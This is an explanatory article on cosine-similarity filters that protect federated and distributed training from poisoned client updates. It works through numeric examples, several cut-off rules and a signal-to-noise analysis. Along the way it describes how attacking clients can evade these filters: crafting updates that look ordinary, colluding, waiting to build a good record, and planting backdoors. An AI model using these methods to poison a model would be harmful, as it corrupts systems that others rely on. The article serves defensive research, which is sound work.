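# Cosine-similarity filters against poisoned gradients in distributed and federated learning

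## What is a cosine-similarity filter, and what is it meant to stop?

A cosine-similarity filter is a safeguard for machine-learning models that many computers train together. Each computer sends a central server a vector, a long list of numbers describing a proposed change to the shared model. The filter measures the angle between each vector and a reference vector, which in the basic version is the mean of all the vectors sent. The server excludes from its average any vector whose angle is too large. The filter is meant to keep a faulty or dishonest participant from spoiling the shared model.

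### One round of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on its training examples. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A short enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so training estimates it from a small random batch at each step, with some error.

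When many machines share this work, training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to the participants, here called clients (in data centres the usual word is workers). Each client computes an update on its own data and sends it back. The server combines the updates by some aggregation rule, takes a step, and begins again. In the standard case the rule is a plain average:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average of the clients' gradients

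The learning rate sets the length of the step. Averaging also cancels part of the random error in the separate gradients.

In a data centre, one operator owns all the machines and can shuffle the data among them, so that every client gets examples from the same distribution (IID data). *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning for phones, which keep their owners' photos and messages and send only updates to the server. The data therefore can't be shuffled. They are non-IID because one person's typing doesn't represent everyone's, and some people type far more than others. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives typical figures of up to 1,000 clients in a data centre, 2 to 100 when the clients are organisations such as hospitals, and as many as ten billion when they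 are devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. Since a federated server has no access to the raw data, it cannot check an update by recomputing it.

What the clients send also varies. In the simplest scheme, each client sends one gradient. Because phones have slow connections, McMahan and colleagues let each client take several training steps locally and send only the result. The two schemes are equivalent if the client takes a single local step. With more steps, the client computes each later gradient after its copy of the model has already moved towards its own data, so the total change is no longer the gradient of any particular function. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained this way over the internet, with 30 local steps between exchanges and no one vetting who joined. A filter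 compares both kinds of update in the same way, as vectors.

### Why one client can move the average anywhere

Suppose five clients train a model with two parameters, and the server averages their gradients. Four clients are honest and send (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2), whose mean is (2, 1). The fifth wants the average of all five gradients to be (−3, 0), so they must sum to (−15, 0). The honest gradients sum to (8, 4), so the fifth client sends (−23, −4).

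Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if a rule takes a fixed weighted sum of the updates, a single client can force it to output any vector, provided that client's weight is not zero. The proof uses the same subtraction as above. The client must know what the others sent to hit a target exactly, but it can wreck the average without knowing this. In the example above, if the fifth client sends (−1000, 0), the mean becomes about (−198, 1).

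Harmful gradients can also come from faulty hardware, without any attacker. Hardware sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an error, a fault known as silent data corruption, and the wrong value can pass through a gradient into the model. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3 to such faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that these faults could affect training every week or two, and adds that the errors with the largest immediate effect do not always cause lasting damage.

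### The angle as a test

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2) have an inner product of 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The vector u has a cosine of 1 with (4, 2), which is u doubled; 0 with (−1, 2), which is at a right angle to u; and −1 with (−2, −1), which points in the opposite direction.

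Now let the fifth client reverse an honest gradient and send (−2, −1). The mean of all five updates is (1.2, 0.6), and the scores are:

| Client | Update | Cosine with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| B | (3, 1) | 0.99 |
| C | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| D | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| E | (−2, −1) | −1.00 |

If the server excludes every gradient with a negative score, it drops client E and recovers the honest mean, (2, 1). Without the filter, the step would point in the same direction but be 40% shorter, so a single reversed gradient of ordinary size slows training but doesn't misdirect it.

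Building such a filter requires choosing a reference, a score and a cut-off. For the reference, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use the mean of all clients' updates, while *FLTrust* (2020) has the server compute its own update on a small set of data it trusts. The score here is the cosine between each update and the reference. The cut-off determines which updates are excluded. Lesaignoux and colleagues offer both a preset threshold and the average of that round's scores. *FLTrust* sets the cut-off at zero and also uses the scores above it as weights in the average.

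The filter is vulnerable because one large update can distort the reference. If client E had sent (−23, −4), the mean would have shifted to (−3, 0), E would have scored 0.99, and all four honest clients would have had negative scores. Lesaignoux and colleagues limit this effect by scaling all updates to the same length before computing the reference.

### What the attacker can do

Research on these defences takes its worst case from distributed computing: a Byzantine client, which may send any vector for any reason. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) list crashes, buggy software, hacking and corrupted data among the possible causes. They also note that a server cannot tell a Byzantine client from an honest one with unusual data. Every guarantee therefore has to assume that honest clients resemble one another to some degree.

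The share of clients that are Byzantine matters most. Defences commonly assume it is below half, because if attackers are the majority, the honest clients look like the outliers. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) makes this assumption. For networks of phones, even a much smaller share may be unrealistic. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) observed in *Back to the Drawing Board* that 25% of the users of Google's keyboard app would mean 250 million compromised devices. At shares they thought realistic, the plain average held up better than the theory suggests. On a handwriting task, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients had corrupted data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients crafted their updates directly.

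That result is compatible with the proof that one client is enough. The proof assumes that the attacker takes part in the round, but if 0.01% of phones are compromised and each round uses 50 chosen at random, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that simple measures, such as a cap on the length of each update, protect such systems as well as elaborate ones do. Their argument is weaker where there are few clients or anyone may join. One dishonest member among five hospitals is already 20%, although Shejwalkar and colleagues considered deliberate sabotage unlikely between institutions bound by contract.

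The danger also depends on what the attackers know. Blanchard and colleagues assume they know everything, including the aggregation rule and every honest update of the round. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning, separates attacks that use only the client's own data and training from attacks that need to see other clients' updates. The second kind is far more dangerous to a filter because it can shape a vector to look ordinary.

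Attackers may also collude. Blanchard and colleagues showed how two clients can defeat a server that picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends a vector so remote that it drags the mean far away, and the other sends that mean, which the server is then certain to pick. *XFED* (2026) instead studies compromised clients that never communicate, such as phones infected by the same malware. It argues that this is more realistic, since the rest can keep attacking after some are discovered. Attackers can also choose when to attack. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, consider an attacker who behaves well for many rounds, builds up a good record with the server, and turns malicious only when the model is nearly finished.

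Attackers also differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that carry a trigger and leaves its ordinary behaviour intact. For example, a car might read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. A client planting a backdoor has a strong incentive to send an update that resembles an honest one.

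### The simple attacks

Most experiments begin with a handful of crude attacks that need no knowledge of other clients:

| Attack | What the client sends |
|---|---|
| Random vector | Draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, in place of an update |
| Added noise | Its honest update plus random noise |
| Noisy inputs | An update that it computes correctly, but on inputs corrupted by noise |
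| Sign flipping | Its honest update multiplied by a negative number |
| Label flipping | An update from training on wrong labels; with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 2 becomes class 7 |

The first three are forms of noise poisoning. Noisy inputs and label flipping are data poisoning, because the client tampers with its examples and then follows the protocol correctly. In the others, the client tampers with the vector itself, which is called model poisoning.

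Some attacks use noise with a nonzero mean. Li and colleagues used a mean of 0.1, and Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, used 0.25. Besides blurring an update, this noise shifts every parameter the same way on average, so several attackers who use it push their updates in a shared direction. It therefore tests a direction-based filter differently from zero-mean noise.

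### Why designers turned to direction

Cosine similarity is appealing largely because it ignores the length of an update. Honest updates differ in length for reasons such as how much data a client holds or how many local steps it takes, so a rule that penalizes unusual length will penalize some honest clients. An attacker can also keep an update's length normal and change only its direction. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) recommends cosine distance for this case.

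Direction also affects whether training makes progress. For a short step, the loss falls if the server's aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient and rises if the product is negative. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define a resilient rule as one whose aggregate points, on average, to the same side as the true gradient. The same requirement can be applied to each client's gradient. A sign-flipped gradient fails it, as client E's did, and *FLTrust* discards updates with negative scores because they would pull the model backwards. However, the server doesn't have the true gradient, so it uses a reference instead, and the test can be no more reliable than that reference.

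Comparing every update with one reference takes time proportional to the number of clients times the number of parameters. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, so it has to compare every pair. With 1,000 clients, that is 499,500 comparisons instead of 1,000. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) reports that, in tests with 100 clients, its cosine-based rule took 0.35 seconds a round, against 4.51 for a variant of Krum and 0.03 for the plain average. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a cosine filter partly because its arithmetic is simple enough for a server to prove cryptographically that it applied the filter correctly, without revealing anyone's update.

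Because cosine similarity ignores length, the updates (2, 1) and (2000, 1000) receive the same score, but the second would dominate any average that included it. A cosine filter therefore needs a separate control on size. *FLTrust* rescales every client's update to the length of the server's own. Lidin and colleagues check participants using measured loss rather than angles, but they also scale contributions relative to the median length for the same reason.

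## How does a filter built on the mean gradient decide whom to exclude?

After scoring every client, the server needs a cutoff for excluding those with low scores. Designers have set this cutoff in several ways, which can exclude different clients even when the scores are the same. For example, suppose a round has six clients and the model has two parameters. Clients A to E are honest, but E holds unusual data, so its update points somewhat away from the others. Client F is an attacker who wants to push the model sideways. The mean of the six updates is about (3.17, 1.17).

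| Client | Update | Cosine with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 0.9942 |
| B | (3, 1) | 0.9995 |
| C | (5, 2) | 0.9996 |
| D | (2, 1) | 0.9939 |
| E | (5, −1) | 0.8523 |
| F | (0, 3) | 0.3457 |

Ideally the server would drop F, keep E, and recover the honest mean, (3.8, 0.8).

### Adaptive Federated Averaging

In 2019 Muñoz-González and colleagues published Adaptive Federated Averaging, a filter that takes its cut-off from the spread of the round's own scores. The server works as follows:

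1. It averages the clients' vectors, weighting each client by its number of training examples times an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how reliable that client has been.
2. It computes the cosine between this average and each client's vector.
3. It computes the mean, the median and the standard deviation σ of these scores.
4. If the mean is below the median, it removes every client that scores less than the median minus ξσ. Otherwise it removes every client that scores more than the median plus ξσ.
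5. If it has removed anyone, it raises ξ and goes back to step 1 with the clients that remain. If not, it adopts the current average.

The multiplier ξ starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 with each pass.

If the six clients have equal amounts of data and equal reliability, their scores have a median of 0.994, a mean of 0.864 and a standard deviation of 0.238. A few very low scores pull down the mean but hardly move the median, so a mean below the median suggests that the outliers are low scores. The cut-off is two standard deviations below the median, or 0.994 − 2 × 0.238 = 0.518, and the filter excludes client F because its score is lower than that.

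The server then averages A to E and scores them again. E's score rises to 0.919, since F no longer pulls the mean away from it. The median is now 0.985 and the standard deviation only 0.029. With ξ at 2.5, the cut-off is 0.913, so E stays and the loop ends, leaving the server with the mean of the honest gradients.

The filter makes a second pass because a gross attack can hide a subtle one. While F is present, σ is so large that a mildly suspicious client doesn't stand out. But removing an outlier shrinks σ, so the remaining honest clients lie more standard deviations from the median, and ξ has to rise to compensate. If ξ had stayed at 2, the second cut-off would have been 0.927 and the filter would have excluded E too. If the scores of 100 honest clients followed a normal distribution, about two would lie more than 2σ below the median, and fewer than one would lie more than 2.5σ below it.

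Removing clients that score too high can catch an update long enough to pull the mean gradient toward its own direction. In the earlier example, the attacker sent (−23, −4) and scored 0.99, while the four honest clients scored between −1.00 and −0.45. The mean score, −0.46, is above the median, −0.89, so the server checks for unusually high scores. Its cut-off is −0.89 + 2 × 0.75, or about 0.60, and it removes the attacker for scoring above that. Algorithm 1 in the paper gives this inequality correctly, but the prose reverses it, so a server that followed the prose would remove the four honest clients and keep the attacker.

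### The record of past rounds

The reliability estimate in step 1 comes from a record that the server keeps on each client. The record is a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown probability, in this case the probability that the client sends a good update. It has two parameters, α and β. Both start at 3, as if the client had already sent three good updates and three bad ones. Every round that the client survives adds 1 to α, and every exclusion adds 1 to β. Then:

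reliability = α / (α + β)

A new client has a reliability of 0.5. Ten good rounds raise it to 13/16, or 0.81, while an exclusion in the first round lowers it to 3/7, or 0.43. A client with a poor record therefore has less influence on the average even when it passes the filter.

The server also uses the record to block a client for the rest of training once the distribution puts more than 95% probability on the client's rate of good updates being one half or less. Muñoz-González and colleagues write that this takes at least five bad rounds, but by their formula five bad rounds from the start give a probability of only 0.945, and six give 0.967. Perhaps they numbered the rounds from zero. The paper also gives the threshold once as 0.5 instead of 0.95, which must be a slip, because at 0.5 a single exclusion would block a new client.

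Old rounds count as much as recent ones, which favours an attacker who waits. A client that has behaved well for 20 rounds has α = 23 and β = 3. By the same formula, the server would block it only after excluding it in 33 consecutive rounds. The filter can still remove its update in each of those rounds, but any update that gets through carries most of the weight the client earned by behaving well.

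The algorithm can also block honest clients. Grama, Musat and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare*, ran it on heart-disease records split among five clients, two of them bad, with noise added to protect privacy. The server blocked both bad clients and one honest one. This did not harm the final model, but they warned that the algorithm needs careful tuning to avoid blocking honest participants.

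### Whole models or updates?

The example so far has scored updates, but Adaptive Federated Averaging, as published, scores each client's complete new parameters (the old parameters plus its update) by comparing them with the averaged parameters. Every client starts the round from the same model, so the vectors all contain the same old parameters, which make up most of their content.

Suppose the old model is a vector of length 100, and two clients send updates of length 1 that are at right angles to it and opposite to each other. The updates have a cosine of −1. The resulting models are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and their cosine is

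(100 × 100 − 1 × 1) / (100² + 1²) = 9,999 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9998

Two clients that disagree completely about where the model should go are therefore only about one degree apart.

A fixed cut-off of the usual size doesn't work when the filter compares whole models, because a client would have to turn its model by more than 90 degrees to score below zero. Lesaignoux and colleagues, who refer to both clients' "weights" and their updates, used a cut-off of 0.903 when they timed their system. Applied to whole models, that cut-off would let through almost any update at right angles to the old model, unless the update was nearly half as long as the model. Adaptive Federated Averaging can still work on whole models because its cut-off depends on the spread of the scores, so it adjusts when they are close together.

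What the score measures also changes. When the updates are short compared with the model and at right angles to it, the cosine is approximately

1 − (distance between the client's model and the mean model)² / (2 × length of the model²)

This is a measure of distance, so the length of an update matters again. Suppose the six clients in the table had started from a model of length 100 at right angles to all their updates. Their scores would all lie between 0.9993 and 1. Client C, whose update scores highest by direction, would fall to fourth because its update is long. F would still come last, and the algorithm would still remove only F.

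Whether a filter should test distance depends on its purpose. A distance test detects oversized updates, but it also penalizes honest clients that take longer steps than the rest. To compare only directions, the server needs to subtract the previous model from the model each client sent before computing the cosine.

### A fixed cut-off at zero

In Secure-CHG, the server computes the plain mean of all updates, scores each client by the cosine similarity between its update and that mean, and excludes every client with a negative score. Che and colleagues reason that an update more than 90 degrees from the mean opposes what most clients are trying to do.

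Given the table's scores, this rule excludes nobody. E passes, and so does F, which is about 70 degrees from the mean, so the server's average stays at (3.17, 1.17). The rule excludes only updates that point against the mean, such as sign-flipped ones.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) recommends a loose cosine-similarity cut-off, such as zero, followed by a further robust aggregation step, because no cut-off on direction limits a gradient's length. Its filter uses a gradient that the server computes itself as the reference.

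Che and colleagues add a second filter that uses only the gradients of the network's last layer. For each client that passed the sign test, the server lists the cosines between its last-layer gradient and everyone else's, compresses the list to two numbers, and measures how well these agree with the centre of the group. It smooths the result over rounds and accepts only clients above the first quartile. At least a quarter of the clients that reach this step therefore fail it in every round, even if all of them are honest.

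Both filters run only early in training. The server monitors the loss and switches them off when progress over the last five rounds has practically stopped, or when the latest round has improved the loss by less than half the recent average. It does this because honest updates have little direction in common near convergence, and their mean shrinks towards random noise. Che and colleagues estimate that honest and malicious clients then each have about an even chance of a negative score. Their estimate ignores each client's own contribution to the mean, which raises that client's score, but the sign no longer separates the two groups even when this contribution is included.

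### A cut-off from the median absolute deviation

A cutoff based on the standard deviation can miss outliers because the outliers themselves enlarge the standard deviation. The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this problem. To compute it, the server finds the median score, measures how far each score lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.

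*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses a cut-off of this kind against label flipping. Its first version relied only on each client's report of how accurate the shared model was on the client's own data, and treated clients that reported low accuracy as suspect. An attacker can report a false figure, so the current version also checks the updates. For each parameter of the last layer, the server takes the median of the clients' changes rather than the mean. It then scores each client by the cosine between the client's own last-layer change and this vector of medians. It flags any client that scores more than three scaled MADs below the median score, but never flags a client for a high score.

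To compare the cut-offs alone, apply this one to the scores in the table. The median is 0.9940, and the distances from it are:

| Client | Distance from the median score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.0055 |
| C | 0.0056 |
| D | 0.0001 |
| E | 0.1417 |
| F | 0.6483 |

The median of these distances is 0.0055, and the scaled value is 0.0082. The cut-off is therefore 0.994 − 3 × 0.0082 = 0.969, and the server flags both F and E. If the server instead uses the vector of medians, (3.5, 1), as the reference, E's score rises to 0.889, but the cut-off is then 0.942, so the server still flags E.

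The filter excludes E because four of the six clients have very similar scores, which makes the MAD tiny. With few clients this can easily happen by chance. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), which scores clients by squared distance instead of angle, guards against this by keeping the scale at or above a set fraction of the median score. If the scale in the example could not fall below 0.05, the cut-off would be 0.844 and E would stay. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the standard deviation instead, but only when the MAD is numerically zero, so it would still exclude E.

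The scores alone cannot show whether E is honest or a second attacker, so excluding E does not mean that the MAD is too strict. If E had been an attacker, the same cut-off would have been right to exclude it, and Adaptive Federated Averaging would have been wrong to keep it.

To limit the damage from such errors, Rahman and colleagues have the server exclude a client only after six flags, rather than after a single round, and never exclude more than 40% of the clients. In their test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the server found every attacker whether the multiple of the MAD was 2.5, 3 or 3.5. They caution that MNIST is an easy task.

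### How many attackers does each rule allow for?

Some filters require the number of attackers as an input. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes one that ranks K models by their cosine similarity to a median model and keeps the top K − f − 1, where f is the number of malicious participants. With f = 1, this filter would keep four of the six clients in the example and exclude both E and F. It would still exclude one client if f were 0.

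The cut-offs at zero, at ξ standard deviations and at three MADs work without this number because they let the count of exclusions vary from round to round. They do assume that attackers are a minority. If more than half of the clients are honest, the median score must lie between the lowest and highest honest scores. Muñoz-González and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the median score must belong to an honest client, but an attacker's score can fall among the honest ones and be the median. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) also relies on the median lying within the honest range when it sets a cut-off from the median and the MAD to find clients that contribute no real training.

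If attackers are a minority, the median score stays within the range of the honest clients' scores, but those scores depend on the reference. When the reference is a vector of medians, as in the current AntiFLipper, a minority cannot push any entry beyond the range of the honest values. The mean gives no such protection. Che and colleagues also assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, yet with a cut-off at zero, the single client that sent (−23, −4) would make the server exclude all four honest ones. That rule's outcome depends on how far the attackers shift the mean, which is only partly determined by their number. Adaptive Federated Averaging uses the same kind of reference and recovers in that example only because it can also remove the clients with the highest scores.

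AntiFLipper limits how many clients the server can exclude. If 45% of the clients are malicious, the server cannot exclude them all, even though they are a minority.

A rule also has to handle rounds with no attacker, which in many systems will be most of them. Without F in the example, the cut-off at zero keeps all five honest clients. Adaptive Federated Averaging, starting with ξ = 2, sets a cut-off of 0.927 on the scores of A to E and removes E, an honest client it kept when F was present. The MAD rule also flags E.

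Lesaignoux and colleagues recognised this problem in their own design. When they use the round's average score as the cut-off, at least one client must fall below it unless all the scores are equal, and they warn that a forced split can exclude up to half of the honest clients. They therefore add a test that first decides whether the scores form one group or two. AntiFLipper waits for repeated flags before excluding a client, which protects a client that has an unlucky round. But if E's data stay unusual, the server will keep flagging E and eventually exclude it.

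## What scores do honest gradients and random noise receive?

The worked examples so far had two parameters, and vectors in two dimensions often line up by chance. Real models have millions of parameters, and two unrelated vectors in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so scores that look low may be normal. Among 50 clients, an honest one may score only 0.17, while one that sends random numbers scores 0.12.

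### Why unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles

The inner product of two vectors is a sum of one product per parameter. If the vectors are unrelated, each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products mostly cancel. For random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in a million. A cosine of 0.05 between two vectors with a million parameters is therefore 50 standard deviations above the average for random directions, even though the angle between them is 87 degrees.

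Honest gradients have the true gradient in common, so their cosine similarity depends on how large this shared part is compared with each client's random deviation. *A Universal Metric of Dataset Similarity for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (2024) points out that vectors with common features need not become orthogonal in high dimensions. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, argue that cosine similarity may fail to detect honest clients in large models because it tends to zero in high dimensions, which is true of unrelated vectors but not necessarily of honest gradients.

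### The score of an honest client

Let G be the true gradient, which a client would obtain by averaging over unlimited data. Client i works from a limited batch and sends

g_i = G + e_i

where e_i is a random deviation. Assume that the deviations average to zero, are independent of one another, and are isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, split updates in the same way, into a mean and independent noise, even when each update contains many local steps. With non-IID data, each client would have its own G, so this simple model describes IID data.

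The signal-to-noise ratio S is the squared length of G divided by the expected squared length of one deviation. Because the cosine ignores length, we can choose units in which the deviation has an expected squared length of 1. The squared length of G is then S. In high dimensions, G and all the deviations are nearly at right angles to one another, which gives the three quantities in the cosine:

- The client's own gradient has a squared length of S + 1.
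- The mean of n clients is G plus the sum of the deviations divided by n. That sum has a squared length of about n, so the mean has a squared length of S + 1/n.
- The inner product of the two is also S + 1/n. G contributes S, and the client's deviation contributes 1/n because the mean contains one n-th of it.

The score is therefore about

(S + 1/n) / √((S + 1)(S + 1/n)) = √((S + 1/n) / (S + 1))

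With 50 clients, this is 0.71 at S = 1, 0.17 at S = 0.01 and 0.14 at S = 0.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. A larger model only makes the scores cluster more tightly around the value the formula gives. With a million parameters and isotropic deviations, nearly all honest scores lie within 0.003 of that value, so a fixed cut-off admits either almost every honest client or almost none. The cut-off of 0.903 that Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests would admit the honest clients in a group of 50 only if S were above about 4.3.

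### Each client's share in the mean

At S = 0 the clients have nothing in common, yet each still scores 0.14. This comes from self-inclusion: the mean contains a fiftieth of the client's own vector. If the server instead compares the client with the mean of the other n − 1 clients, the inner product falls to S and the score becomes

S / √((S + 1)(S + 1/(n − 1)))

For 50 clients, that is 0.70 at S = 1, 0.06 at S = 0.01 and exactly 0 at S = 0. Self-inclusion adds little to the score when the shared signal is strong, but accounts for most of it when the signal is weak.

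The score also depends on the number of clients. At S = 0 it is 1/√n, or 0.45 for five clients, 0.14 for 50 and 0.03 for 1,000. A cut-off of 0.1 would exclude none of five honest hospitals, whatever their data. With 1,000 honest phones and S = 0.005, each phone would score about 0.08, so the same cut-off would exclude them all.

The same 1/n term gets in the way of measuring S. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), which compares the signal and noise in gradients, corrects for it because even the mean of pure noise has some length. A server could make a similar correction. Let r be the squared length of the mean divided by the average squared length of the clients' gradients. If all clients are honest, then

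S = (r − 1/n) / (1 − r)

For 50 clients and r = 0.03, this gives S = 0.01. Without the correction, the estimate would be three times as high.

### A client that sends only noise

Now let one of the n clients send a random vector of the same length as an honest gradient. It is nearly at right angles to G and to everyone's deviation, so its inner product with the mean comes entirely from its own share. Its score is

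√((S + 1) / ((n − 1)²S + n + S))

For 50 clients, the scores are:

| S | Honest client | Honest client, left out of the mean | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

At S = 1, almost any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.7 separates noise from honest gradients, but at S = 0 the two receive exactly the same score.

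A cut-off at zero doesn't exclude noise even at S = 1. The noise vector's score of 0.03 is small, but with a million parameters it varies by only about 0.001, so it almost never falls below zero. Leaving each client out of the mean it is compared with would lower the noise vector's score to zero on average, and it would then pass about half the time. The zero cut-off that Che and colleagues use catches only updates that point against the majority's direction, and a random vector is nearly orthogonal to that direction.

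Rules that adapt to the round's scores do much better in this model. At S = 0.01, honest clients score 0.172 and the noise vector scores 0.117. Both scores are low, but the gap is about 55 times the chance variation in a model with a million parameters, so a cut-off based on the standard deviation or the median absolute deviation would exclude the noise vector. Leaving each client out of the mean it is compared with barely widens the gap, because it lowers both scores by nearly the same amount. The gap falls below the chance variation only when S drops to about 0.0001.

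Scores also depend on the number of clients. With five clients and S = 1, the noise vector makes up so much of the mean that it scores 0.30, compared with 0.77 for an honest client in a round without attackers.

Admitting one random-noise vector does little harm. If one of 50 clients sends noise as long as an honest gradient, the mean loses 2% of its signal and the squared length of its noise grows by about 2%. The harm grows if many clients send noise or if the noise vectors are much longer than honest gradients, and very long ones can dominate the mean.

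### Noise added to an honest gradient

An attacker can also compute an honest gradient and add random noise to it. Suppose the noise is c times as long as the gradient. Since the two are nearly at right angles, the sum is √(1 + c²) times as long as the original. The noise adds almost nothing to the inner product with the mean, apart from its own small share, so the score falls by a factor of about

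1 / √(1 + c²)

Noise as long as the gradient (c = 1) therefore costs only 29% of the score. With 50 clients and S = 1, the results are:

| Length of noise, c | Score by the simple formula | Score including the noise's own share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

A cut-off of 0.5 admits noise up to about 1.1 times the gradient's length. A cut-off of zero has no effect, because the score never falls below 0.27. The score rises again once the noise is long enough to pull the mean towards its own direction.

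A fixed cut-off also tolerates more added noise when S is higher, because the honest gradients are cleaner. At S = 10, the honest score is 0.95, and a cut-off of 0.5 admits noise up to about 1.8 times the gradient's length. At S = 0.1, the same cut-off excludes all the honest clients along with the attacker.

At c = 1, admitting noise from a single attacker among 50 clients raises the squared length of the noise in the mean by only 4%. At c = 5, it doubles the squared length, the same effect as averaging 25 honest clients instead of 50.

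### How large is S during training?

S equals the number of examples in a client's batch divided by a quantity called the gradient noise scale, which compares the variation between single examples with the squared length of the true gradient. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, measured the noise scale in 433 training runs. It reached hundreds of images for diffusion models, which generate pictures, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, and about a million tokens for language models. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

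A client that computes its gradient on 200 images has S = 1 if the noise scale is 200, but S = 0.01 if the noise scale is 20,000. For a language model with a noise scale of a million tokens, a client that uses 10,000 tokens per gradient has S = 0.01 and would need a hundred times as many tokens to reach S = 1. Honest clients with small batches can therefore easily score below 0.2.

These measurements are also relevant to the worry that cosine similarity breaks down in large models. Aach and colleagues found that models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss, including language models from 22 million to a billion parameters. Large models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. The estimates are also sensitive to training settings. For one language model, raising the learning rate 8- or 16-fold changed the measured noise scale by nearly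 a factor of ten.

As training progresses, the noise scale rises and S falls, partly because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, while the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions. The noise itself may also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) moved the parameters of OLMo2 language models by random amounts and found that gradient noise increased with distance from the starting point. This is only indirect evidence about a training run, because the moves were random rather than training steps.

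S grows in proportion to batch size. When Li and colleagues increased the batch from 64 to 2,500 images, which was all the data each client had, several aggregation rules became more robust to an attack whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones. But only their own rule, which clips long updates and then groups clients by cosine similarity, reached acceptable accuracy.

Taking several local steps has a similar effect. If the true gradient keeps roughly the same direction over H steps, the shared part of the update grows by a factor of H, while the random part grows by only √H. S therefore rises by a factor of about H. With 50 local steps, an S of 0.1 becomes 5, and an honest client's score among 50 clients rises from 0.33 to 0.91.

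### What experiments have measured

This may explain a contrast that Li and colleagues found among 20 clients with IID data. When each client sent a single gradient, the cosines between pairs of clients varied widely and many were negative, but when each took 50 local steps before sending an update, the updates pointed in almost the same direction.

*MT-DAO* (2025) also reports a high score for language-model training. Four workers with IID data took 32 local steps between exchanges, and the cosine between a worker's update and the average of all four was above 0.95. Self-inclusion alone would give 0.5 with so few workers, but by the formula a score of 0.95 requires S to be about 6.7. Much of the agreement probably comes from the optimizer, which gives heavy weight to momentum, a running average of past gradients. All the workers start a round with the same momentum, and about 97% of it remains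 after 32 steps. The cosines were lower when the momentum faded faster. A high score in such a system therefore partly reflects the shared momentum, and a client could get one without computing a useful gradient.

Local training doesn't always make clients' updates agree. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) trained a next-word predictor on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, with each client holding one author's posts. When 50 clients trained locally in each round, their updates were almost orthogonal on average. Each update's deviation includes differences between authors as well as sampling noise, and extra local steps don't average away the differences between authors.

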